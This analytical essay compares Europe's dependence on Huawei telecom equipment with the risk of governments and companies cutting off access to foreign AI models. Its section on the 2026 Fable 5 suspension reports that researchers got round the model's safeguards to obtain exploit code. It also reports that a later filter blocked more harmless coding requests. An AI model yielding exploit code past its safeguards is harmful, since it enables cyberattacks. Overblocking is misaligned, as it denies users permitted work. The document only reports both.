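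The largest forecast, by the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the accounting firm KPMG, put the loss to telecoms at about €57 billion over five years and the loss to the whole economy at €367–370 billion. These totals mix replacement costs with knock-on effects and cannot be compared with the other forecasts. Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* says the chamber and KPMG have not answered any of the 13 questions the consultancy submitted about their method.

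The forecasts come from organizations with positions to defend. The editor of the trade site Light Reading wrote that GSMA was a poor source because Huawei largely funds it, partly as one of the biggest exhibitors at its annual trade fair. He added that this connection does not make the study wrong, and Huawei says it had no part in it, according to Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa*. Strand Consult overstates what operators should have known. It says all 27 member states agreed in 2019 to phase out high-risk suppliers, but the 5G Toolbox appeared in 2020 and let each government choose its own restrictions.

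The study also predicts that with fewer suppliers left, prices would rise by 24 percent for mobile equipment, 19 percent for fixed and 10 percent for transport. Operators would pay about €8.5 billion more for equipment between 2027 and 2030. These figures come from a test that regulators use to screen mergers, which measures companies' incentive to raise prices and does not forecast what they will charge. Strand Consult replies that Europe is only about 12 percent of the world market for radio equipment and that prices generally fell while the number of major makers shrank from more than twenty to a handful. That reply is persuasive about the past but less reassuring about a Europe that would buy nearly all its radios from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung and have few alternatives if one of them failed.

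### How much operators would have spent anyway

Phone companies replace their radio equipment regularly, so part of the removal bill is spending they would have made later anyway. CybersecAsia's *Questions over industry influence surface as EU considers forced removal* (2026) reports that critics of the GSMA Intelligence study say it overlooks these routine upgrades. The study gives the full price of buying and installing new equipment, and it puts operators' planned spending on the restricted types of equipment at nearly €42 billion for 2027–2030, or about €10.5 billion a year. At that rate, the removal bill equals roughly three to four years of normal investment. But if an operator has already budgeted for a new radio in 2029, the added cost of buying it from Nokia instead of Huawei is less than the radio's full price.

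An operator loses less on early removal when it has more notice. If radios last ten years, their ages are spread evenly and each loses a tenth of its original value a year, an operator with three years' notice will replace 30 percent of them as usual before the deadline. The other 70 percent come out with an average of three and a half years of use left, a loss of 70 percent × 3.5/10, or 24.5 percent of the full replacement cost. Under the same assumptions, the loss for any equipment lifetime L and notice period T is (L − T)² / 2L².

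| Notice | Radios replaced on the normal schedule | Value lost by replacing the rest early, as a share of the full bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 40.5% |
| 3 years | 30% | 24.5% |
| 5 years | 50% | 12.5% |
| 7 years | 70% | 4.5% |

On these assumptions, about three-quarters of the spending under a three-year deadline would have happened eventually anyway. Of GSMA Intelligence's central estimate of €19 billion for mobile networks, about €4.7 billion would be extra cost. With five years' notice, the extra cost would be about €2.4 billion.

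The true figure is probably higher. An operator cannot always replace one worn-out radio with another maker's, because the neighbouring equipment has to match, so it has to replace some newer radios too. If every operator in Europe wants crews and equipment in the same three years, prices will rise and work will fall behind schedule, as it did in the United States. Operators also have to raise the cash early, even if they save money later. GSMA Intelligence's estimate works out at €30–42 for each mobile connection, or about one euro a month over three years, which customers would notice but could probably afford.

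Changing suppliers was easiest for operators that did it while upgrading from 4G to 5G, because they were going to visit most of their sites anyway. Strand Consult's favourite example is Denmark, where two of the three national networks, serving about 62 percent of subscribers, ran entirely on Chinese equipment. Both changed suppliers during the upgrade, and in June 2026 the measurement company OpenSignal ranked Denmark first of 29 European countries for network performance. Strand Consult says the Danish, Norwegian and Belgian operators that changed suppliers this way reported no significant extra costs. This suggests the costs were modest, but operators do not usually publish the cost of changing suppliers separately from the cost of an upgrade.

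Vodafone's figures show how hard it is to separate the cost of removing Huawei equipment from the cost of ordinary upgrades. In February 2020 the company said it would spend about €200 million over five years to remove Huawei equipment from its European core networks. Strand Consult observes that Vodafone had no commercial 5G core then and would have had to buy new cores anyway. Vodafone also warned that it would have to delay 5G if governments forced it to replace its 4G radios early.

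Long notice saves money only if operators act on it. By Strand Consult's count, about 30 of the EU's roughly 100 5G networks still get between 35 and 100 percent of their radio equipment from Chinese suppliers, and many of these operators bought it after the toolbox appeared. They bet that their governments would not make them remove it, and in Germany they have so far been right. They now call the three-year deadline too short, but it would come more than a decade after European governments began to debate the risk.

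## What pressure was applied over Huawei, and by whom

When Beijing has threatened governments over Huawei, it has threatened their exports rather than their phone networks, even though a phone company that would need years to replace its Huawei equipment looks like an easy target. Washington has pressed some of the same governments to exclude Huawei, but Washington's most effective measure was cutting off the company's own supplies.

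| Target | Pressure from | Harm threatened | Harm done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | China | Action against German cars | None known | No ban |
| Faroe Islands, 2019 | China | Loss of a trade deal (reported) | None known | Phone company chose Ericsson |
| Sweden, 2020 | China | Harm to Swedish companies | Ericsson's Chinese sales fell 46% in a year | Ban stayed |
| Australia, from 2018 | China | Loss of trade, over several quarrels | Tariffs and import blocks | Ban stayed |
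| European Union, 2026 | China | Investigations and matching restrictions | None so far | Governments weakened the draft law |
| Germany and Britain, 2019–20 | United States | Less shared intelligence | None known | No immediate ban |
| Britain, 2020 | United States | Loss of Huawei's chip supply | Chip rule took effect | Full 5G ban |

### Chinese threats to trade

In December 2019, while German politicians argued over how far to restrict Huawei, China's ambassador, Wu Ken, said that excluding the company would have "consequences". He noted that German manufacturers made a quarter of the 28 million cars sold in China the year before, and asked whether China could call German cars unsafe, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese ambassador accused of threatening German car industry*.

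China took no known action against German cars. Germany did not ban Huawei, and its 2024 agreements let operators keep the company's radios. It is unclear how much the threat contributed to this, because Chancellor Angela Merkel had resisted a ban before Wu spoke and the operators did not want to pay for new equipment. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote at the time that Merkel already feared Chinese retaliation. If that fear shaped her policy, China benefited without having to carry out a threat.

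China reportedly threatened to pull a trade deal with the Faroe Islands, a self-governing Danish territory of about 50,000 people, if the islands' phone company did not choose Huawei for 5G. China's ambassador to Denmark, Feng Tie, met Faroese ministers on 11 November 2019. Four days later, a broadcaster's microphone picked up an aide telling the trade minister that Feng had made the threat, according to the Associated Press (2019). The Faroese government obtained a court order to keep the recording off the air.

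Accounts differ on whether this was a threat or an offer. Business Recorder (2019) called it a "big carrot", while the Faroese public broadcaster KVF's *Media* said that a free trade deal would be possible only if Huawei got the work. The difference matters little to a government that wants the deal. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that the public has only second-hand accounts of a private meeting. The phone company later chose Ericsson.

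Sweden's telecom regulator barred Huawei and ZTE from 5G networks in October 2020, and China's foreign ministry warned that Swedish companies in China could suffer. Ericsson, Huawei's Swedish competitor, lobbied against the ban, according to the telecom research firm Rethink Research. It had good reason, since it earned nearly 17 times as much in China as in Sweden, according to The Wire China's *The 5G Fracture* (2022).

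In July 2021 China Mobile, the country's largest operator, gave Ericsson 2 percent of a 5G order, down from 11 percent of an earlier one. Ericsson (2021) linked the risk of a smaller share to Sweden's ban on Huawei. Lost market share in mainland China cut Ericsson's sales that year by 7.7 billion kronor, about 3 percent of the total, according to its annual results. Sweden kept the ban, and an appeals court upheld it in 2022.

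Comparisons with Nokia, Ericsson's Finnish rival, give mixed evidence that China was punishing Sweden. Finland passed a similar law without naming Huawei or ZTE, according to Counterpoint Research, and Nokia won 4 percent of the China Mobile order, twice Ericsson's share. But in the next Chinese tender, Ericsson won a share and Nokia got nothing, according to The Hindu's *Ericsson wins 5G radio contracts in China*.

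Nokia's sales in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan had already fallen from almost €2.2 billion in 2019 to about €1.5 billion in 2020, and they fell to €913 million by 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*. A Nokia executive said in 2025 that China was going to exclude both Nokia and Ericsson on national security grounds. Retaliation therefore probably explains Ericsson's sudden fall in 2021, but a broader preference for Chinese suppliers explains more of the later decline. Ericsson blames its most recent decline on Chinese operators moving their spending to AI, according to The Mainstream (2026).

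Ericsson survived the punishment. Its sales outside mainland China grew by 8 percent in 2021, and it became the world's largest seller of mobile radio equipment. Patey adds in *After China* that China had not provided more than a tenth of the company's revenue since 2001.

China's pressure on Australia over Huawei is much harder to separate from the two countries' wider disputes. Australia barred Huawei and ZTE from 5G in August 2018, and China opened an investigation into Australian barley prices that November. China imposed its heaviest penalties only after April 2020, when Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. It put tariffs of 80.5 percent on barley and up to 218 percent on wine, and blocked or delayed coal, lobster and other goods.

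In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including the Huawei ban, the Covid inquiry, blocked investments and laws against foreign interference. Australia kept the Huawei ban, but China lifted the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024, after a new Australian government had improved relations and suspended its complaints at the World Trade Organization.

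### The threat to the European Union

China used the same method against the proposed European cybersecurity law. In April 2026 its commerce ministry warned the European Commission in a 30-page document that China could investigate European businesses and take "reciprocal measures" if the EU designated China a country of concern or forced operators to remove Chinese equipment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China threatens EU firms over cybersecurity plans targeting Chinese companies*. Xinhua's *China urges EU to heed concerns regarding cyber law revision* (2026) named two sets of Chinese rules that the ministry could use.

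Kitson, citing Politico, says EU governments dropped country designations because they feared Chinese retaliation. If that is right, it is the clearest concession China has won in this dispute, though only a partial one, because the EU could still restrict individual suppliers.

Many EU governments also had their own reason to object, because they did not want to give Brussels power over national security, as the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains. Estonia, for example, asked for national governments to help identify risky countries, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. But governments worried only about who decides could have settled for a vote on each designation. Dropping designations altogether went further, which makes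 the retaliation explanation more plausible.

China has continued to complain about bans by individual countries. In November the commerce ministry urged them to correct their "erroneous practices" but did not name any countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026).

### Was the equipment used for spying or sabotage?

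There is no public record of Huawei or Beijing switching off a foreign phone network, deliberately degrading one or withholding support to punish a government. Sharma also finds no publicly confirmed case of state spying through a Huawei backdoor, a hidden way into the equipment. There are several allegations, backed by evidence of widely varying strength.

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, relying on anonymous officials, reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building and Huawei had supplied much of its computer network. China called the report absurd, the head of the African Union's commission called it false, and Huawei denied that its equipment had leaked data. Nobody has shown publicly that Huawei's equipment was responsible for any transfers, and Chinese companies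 had installed other systems there too.

Bloomberg reported in 2019, citing Vodafone's own documents, that the company's engineers had found backdoors in Huawei home routers and other equipment in Italy between 2009 and 2011, and that some backdoors remained after Huawei said it had removed them. Vodafone confirmed that there had been security flaws but said the so-called backdoor was Telnet, a common tool for remote diagnosis, and that outsiders could not have reached it from the internet. It said Huawei had fixed the problems by 2012, and it reported no evidence that anyone had used Telnet to spy.

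The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia, both Huawei customers, spy on political opponents. It said they helped Ugandan police get into the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, and helped Zambian officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers, whom police then arrested. A spokesman for Zambia's ruling party told the newspaper that the telecom regulator worked with Huawei to track down people spreading "fake news". Huawei denied hacking anyone. The Journal found no evidence that executives in China had approved the work, or that anything special about Huawei's equipment had made it possible.

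In 2021, Bloomberg reported the most serious allegation against Huawei. Former officials said that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012, and that the code copied traffic, sent it to China and then deleted itself. Huawei denied this, and no government has published the evidence.

British experts had unusually good access to Huawei's equipment. From 2010, staff with British security clearance examined it at a centre in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw it. In its 2019 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. In one product, the examiners found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including old versions with known flaws. Huawei could not reliably prove that the code it showed the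 examiners was the code running in British networks.

The NCSC attributed these problems to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. This is reassuring about Huawei's intentions but less so about security, because any skilled attacker, including a Chinese one, could exploit a careless mistake, and a backdoor disguised as a mistake might be impossible to tell from a genuine mistake. In 2020 the board reported that the centre had found a flaw of "national significance" in broadband equipment, though it had seen no sign that anyone had used it.

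Spies can break into phone networks that don't use their own country's equipment. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese state hackers had broken into several of the biggest American phone companies, which had bought little or nothing from Huawei. China denied the accusation.

### American pressure and the chip rule

Washington first threatened its allies. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States would not be able to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. The next month the American ambassador in Berlin wrote to Germany's economy minister with a similar warning. Germany faced threats from both the United States and China within a year.

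Neither Germany nor Britain gave in to these warnings. In January 2020 Britain chose to limit Huawei's role rather than ban it, and there is no public evidence that Washington shared less intelligence with either country afterwards. Carrying out the threat would have hurt the United States too, because it also receives intelligence from its allies.

Huawei designed its own advanced chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made them using American machines and software. On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department required any manufacturer using such American technology to get a licence before making Huawei-designed chips for Huawei. The rule applied even to factories outside the United States, so Washington could stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

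The NCSC then reviewed its advice and concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that British examiners could no longer manage the risk. In July the government replaced its January limits with a ban. The Observer later reported that British officials had privately told Huawei that American political pressure was part of the reason. Both explanations can be true, because the American rule changed Huawei's products and also made them politically harder to buy.

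Britain depended on Huawei, but Huawei's own dependence on American technology decided the matter. By 2021 Huawei could not make enough of some high-capacity radio equipment, which lowered its sales by roughly $4 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Mobile Experts* (2022). It fell to third place in the mobile radio market, with 20.4 percent of sales compared with Ericsson's 26.9 percent, but kept its overall lead in telecom equipment.

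Washington had already come close to shutting down ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it for seven years, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining staff involved in breaking sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts, so it stopped its main operations within weeks. MTN, a South African phone company that used ZTE equipment in several countries, warned that the ban could affect its networks. The most serious known threat to the support of Chinese-built networks abroad came from the United States.

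The ban was ZTE's punishment for breaking the law, but President Trump soon linked lifting it to his trade negotiations with China. He lifted it in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its leadership.

The Trump administration has renewed US pressure on Europe, urging the EU to remove Huawei faster while threatening tariffs over European action against American technology companies, according to The Next Web's *China threatens the EU with broad retaliation*.

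### How Ethiopia played its suppliers against each other

Ethiopia's government wanted modern phones without giving up its monopoly over the network. The Economist's *Out of reach* explains that the country's leaders feared the political effects of better communications and saw Chinese suppliers as a way to keep the state in control. Ethiopia's 2006 loan from Chinese state banks was the largest of its type in Africa at the time, and ZTE got the work without a competitive tender.

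Sharma writes that Ethiopia's mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the country had only one supplier for the expansion, and it lost bargaining power as it built more of its network on that supplier's equipment.

In 2013, Ethiopia's government split the next phase of the work, giving Huawei seven zones of the country and ZTE six. Each company offered $800 million of credit for 13 years at about 2 percent interest, according to AidData's *Huawei provides $800 million, China Eximbank-backed supplier's credit*. *Ethiopia signs $1.6bn LTE deal with ZTE, Huawei* (2013) reported that the phone company expected the expansion to double its customers to more than 50 million.

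ZTE then refused to replace an old network in the capital unless it received another $150 million. The government ended its agreement with ZTE in April 2014 and approached Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia did not reply, but Ericsson offered to build four of ZTE's zones for $550 million. As those talks advanced, ZTE agreed to include the replacement in its original price. It kept two zones and signed its new agreement hours before Ericsson signed for the other four.

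AidData's *[Cancelled Portion] China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE* reports that Ericsson first offered a ten-year loan at 7.5 percent. On the full $550 million, that would have cost about $30 million a year more in interest than ZTE's loan. Ericsson lowered the rate in negotiations, but it stayed higher than ZTE's. Ethiopia accepted the higher rate to avoid depending on a supplier that had tried to raise its price.

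Competition between Huawei and ZTE could limit their prices, but their credit came from the same Chinese state bank, so having both would not have protected Ethiopia against pressure from Beijing. Ericsson gave Ethiopia a supplier outside China. A government that uses two AI models from the same country is similarly exposed to pressure from that country.

Ethiopia still had to repay its Chinese loans. It later got four more years to repay Huawei, until 2030. By September 2024, the government recorded the loan's floating rate as 7.26 percent, close to the rate that had made Ericsson's first offer look expensive.

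Several other African governments cancelled contracts with ZTE over concerns about improper conduct, broken purchasing rules or poor work, according to a news report that Sheger Tribune (2014) reposted.

### Which links of the trap held

State credit made the offer cheap, but the removal programmes show that leaving can be expensive once a network is built. Ethiopia changed suppliers for an expansion more easily than European operators have removed equipment already on their masts.

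The other three links did not work as the trap theory predicts. In Germany, Sweden and the EU, China applied pressure when the customer tried to restrict Huawei, and it demanded that the market stay open to the company. China's leverage came from the size of its own market, so it could have punished Ericsson or threatened German carmakers even if their home countries had never installed a Huawei radio. Its leverage in the Faroe Islands, a trade deal, did not depend on installed Huawei equipment either. No public case shows China using such equipment to obtain an unrelated concession.

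Compliance is clearest in Britain, where the government changed course after an American measure. The EU's retreat may be a partial success for China.

Nobody appears to have switched off a network, and a lack of occasions to do so only partly explains why. Australian operators still used Huawei 4G equipment while China was blocking Australian goods. Two large Indian operators used Chinese equipment in June 2020, when a border clash with Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers. There were no confirmed reports of sabotage through that equipment in either country.

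Lack of means is harder to judge. Withholding updates and spare parts would do harm slowly. A faster attack would need remote maintenance access, a malicious update or an unrepaired flaw. The British findings suggest that there were flaws to exploit, but operators can limit a supplier's access and watch for unusual activity.

China also had good reasons for restraint. Sabotaging one network would have given every other Huawei customer a reason to leave, while tariffs on barley or a smaller order for Ericsson did China much less harm and were easy to reverse. The lack of shutdowns is therefore fairly good evidence that Beijing does not use phone networks as a weapon in ordinary disputes, but weak evidence about a war over Taiwan, in which it might care far less about Huawei's future sales.

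## Who can cut off a foreign model, and when it has happened

The US government has forced the shutdown of an AI model used around the world. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone. By comparison, there is no public record of Beijing using Huawei's equipment to shut down a foreign phone network.

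Governments can cut off a foreign model, and so can companies. The maker can refuse a customer, and the cloud company that hosts the model can stop serving it. The licence on an open-weight model can limit what users do with their copies, and any maker can withhold its next model. These powers differ in what stops working and how much warning the user gets.

### The maker's own rules

The maker of a hosted model has the most direct control over access, because it runs or rents the machines that handle requests and can refuse any account. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but many Chinese developers used to reach them anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote to developers there that it would block their traffic from 9 July, giving them about two weeks' notice. Reuters reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, a Chinese lab now also known as Z.ai, quickly offered to help them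 switch. Microsoft said it would keep selling OpenAI's models to Chinese business customers through its cloud.

In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies from using Claude if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, from a country it does not serve, wherever they operate. The ban covers Chinese-owned firms in Singapore as well as firms in Shanghai. Anthropic said such companies might have to share data with Chinese authorities and could use Claude to help build competing models.

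American law did not require either step, and neither company wanted a concession from the users it excluded. Both cut-offs targeted a rival country that had its own suppliers ready.

### The cloud host

A customer who uses a model through a cloud company depends on that company as well as on the model's maker. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, people who used Anthropic's own services got it back that day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

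Some users may not know that they depend on a particular model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a sales platform or coding tool might call Claude in the background, and that some products switch to the newest model automatically. A company could therefore suddenly lose a feature when access to a model it never chose is suspended.

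The host matters for open-weight models too. If a ministry runs a Chinese model on Amazon's machines, Amazon can switch it off even though the maker cannot. In September 2026 Sharma wrote that the Trump administration was reportedly weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Many hosts would probably drop the models if that happened. The ministry could keep its copy, but it would have to find other machines, and three American companies own more than half of the world's capacity in very large data centres. Washington could therefore interrupt a third country's use of a Chinese model without China's help.

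### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

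Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on the Friday of the order trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m., or 3 a.m. on Saturday in London.

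The order applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees. But the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models would keep running, the best of which was Opus 4.8.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. He said the bypass gave users "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested eight other models, one of them Chinese, and reported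 that all eight could write the same exploit code, though it had an obvious interest in that result.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible reason. A news report based on a single source said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

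Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already stopped using Claude after a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the government soon restricted OpenAI as well, making it show officials its GPT-5.6 models before a wider release in July. The government also lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, which supports the security explanation. Security does not explain why the order covered all foreigners and no Americans, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. Officials probably chose export law because it was the fastest tool they had.

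On 26 June the government relaxed the order and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back online the next day.

Returning users got a more restricted product. The new filter blocked more harmless coding requests than before and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also capped subscribers' use of Fable at half their weekly allowance and said they would soon have to pay extra for it.

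### Whether using a model is an export

The order required Anthropic to get a licence from the Commerce Department before letting any foreigner use either model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Early accounts had described the order as a ban, and it had the same effect because Anthropic had no licences that Friday night.

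Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

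The order's legal basis was shaky. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to almost everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

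Commerce's best argument may rest on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a vast number of questions. If enough answers let a developer reproduce some of a model's abilities, providing them releases some of the technology. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

These doubts give a foreign customer little protection. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, long before a court could have ruled. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the maker was obeying the law.

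### What users lost and where they went

The best measurement of the effect on users comes from software developers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, who had used Fable in the three days before the order. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. GitHub users submit changes as pull requests, which someone then accepts, or "merges", into the project. Hua identified the models from these requests, because Claude's coding tool usually adds the model's name.

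| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9–12 June, Fable available | 82.3% |
| During the suspension | 0.9% |
| 2–15 July, Fable available again | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6 percent of the group's pull requests named Opus 4.8. Opus scores about 11 points lower than Fable on a standard coding test, but the developers seem to have got nearly as much done. Having Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release and 5.0 during the suspension.

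The result is less reassuring than it looks. In a sample of the pull requests, 95 percent were merged by the person who wrote them, so merging is weak evidence of quality, and more than 90 percent of pull requests were already being merged before Fable existed. Three days is also too short for anyone to build a business around a model. These developers had an easy replacement from the same company, in the same tool, so their waiting time and switching cost were close to zero in the sum for the harm of a cut-off.

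Others had a harder time. Companies that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The study of developers does not cover users of Mythos 5, who were looking for flaws in important software and had no equivalent model. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

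Within days of the suspension, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as something anyone could download and run anywhere. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its own as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three as responses to the suspension. That is probably true of the timing and the advertising, but training for GLM-5.2 must have begun earlier, since a model like it takes more than a few days to train.

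The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tried to measure the shift using OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers.

Its own figures suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic had 19.1 percent of traffic the week before Fable came out, and lost only 1.5 points from that level. Total traffic also grew by a third, so Anthropic was handling more traffic at the end of June than at the start. The five Chinese companies in the data had 66.8 percent of traffic before Fable and 65.8 percent at the end of the month, so most of GLM's gain seems to have come from other Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek. OpenRouter's customers are also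 unusually willing to switch models, since the service is designed for that, so a ministry or a bank would probably have moved less.

### How Europe, Britain and India responded

In early June, the European Union agreed with Anthropic that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get Mythos 5, but the suspension stopped this. The EU then negotiated with Washington for access to a private company's product. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access, although other reports suggest that ENISA had not yet started using the model.

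The European Commission said measures like the American one must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, argued that the danger was no longer hypothetical and that Europe must develop its own models.

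Britain asked for an exemption from the order. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a Telegraph report in which a source put the chance of special treatment at "zero". American officials indicated that they would probably lift the order for everyone at once, and they did so for Fable.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, asked for assurance against abrupt cut-offs, and American officials said India would keep its access to advanced AI, according to OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). Indian business leaders called for a national fund and wider use of open-source models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described these as proposals with no law or plan behind them.

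There is no public evidence that Washington asked any of these governments for anything in return. The British case is the most telling, because a close ally asked what it could do and was apparently refused outright, with no conditions offered. Washington did get concessions from Anthropic, which promised officials earlier access to its most powerful models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power and staff for joint research. Talks between governments are private, so Washington could still have made a request, but neither the order nor its withdrawal depended on one.

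### Sanctions

Sanctions can be harsher than export controls because they can bar American companies from almost any business with a named person or organisation. The best-known recent targets are officials of the International Criminal Court, which issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister in November 2024.

President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The French AI and Digital Council notes that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court sanctioned in 2025, can no longer use American digital services. These cases did not involve AI models specifically, but the same sanctions would make it risky for an American company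 to give either man access to one.

Unlike the June suspension, these sanctions came with demands. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Washington wanted the court to promise not to prosecute Trump and to drop its investigations of Israeli leaders, and was threatening further sanctions if the court refused. The court had not agreed by then.

Sanctions sometimes hurt users less than they first fear. The French council says Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an order by Trump. Adobe did tell customers there that it would close their accounts, but by the end of the month it had obtained an American licence to keep serving them.

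### Open-weight models and the limits of a licence

A licence is the weakest of these controls because it cannot physically stop anyone from running a model they have already downloaded. The maker would have to sue, probably in a foreign court, and the model would keep working in the meantime.

Some licences still limit who can offer or use a model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with it. A user who rents Kimi from such a host could lose the service if the negotiations failed. Meta's Llama 4 licence bars companies based in the European Union from using the model's image-reading versions directly, although people there may use products that other companies build on them. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions.

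Sharma wrote in September that the US administration was reportedly thinking of putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require a licence to supply it with American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

Neither sanctions nor the Entity List would disable copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. Sanctions could stop American companies from hosting the model or paying Moonshot for support, and the Entity List could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to encryption software, which the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. Academic papers and free software spread the methods anyway, and by 2000 Washington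 had largely given up.

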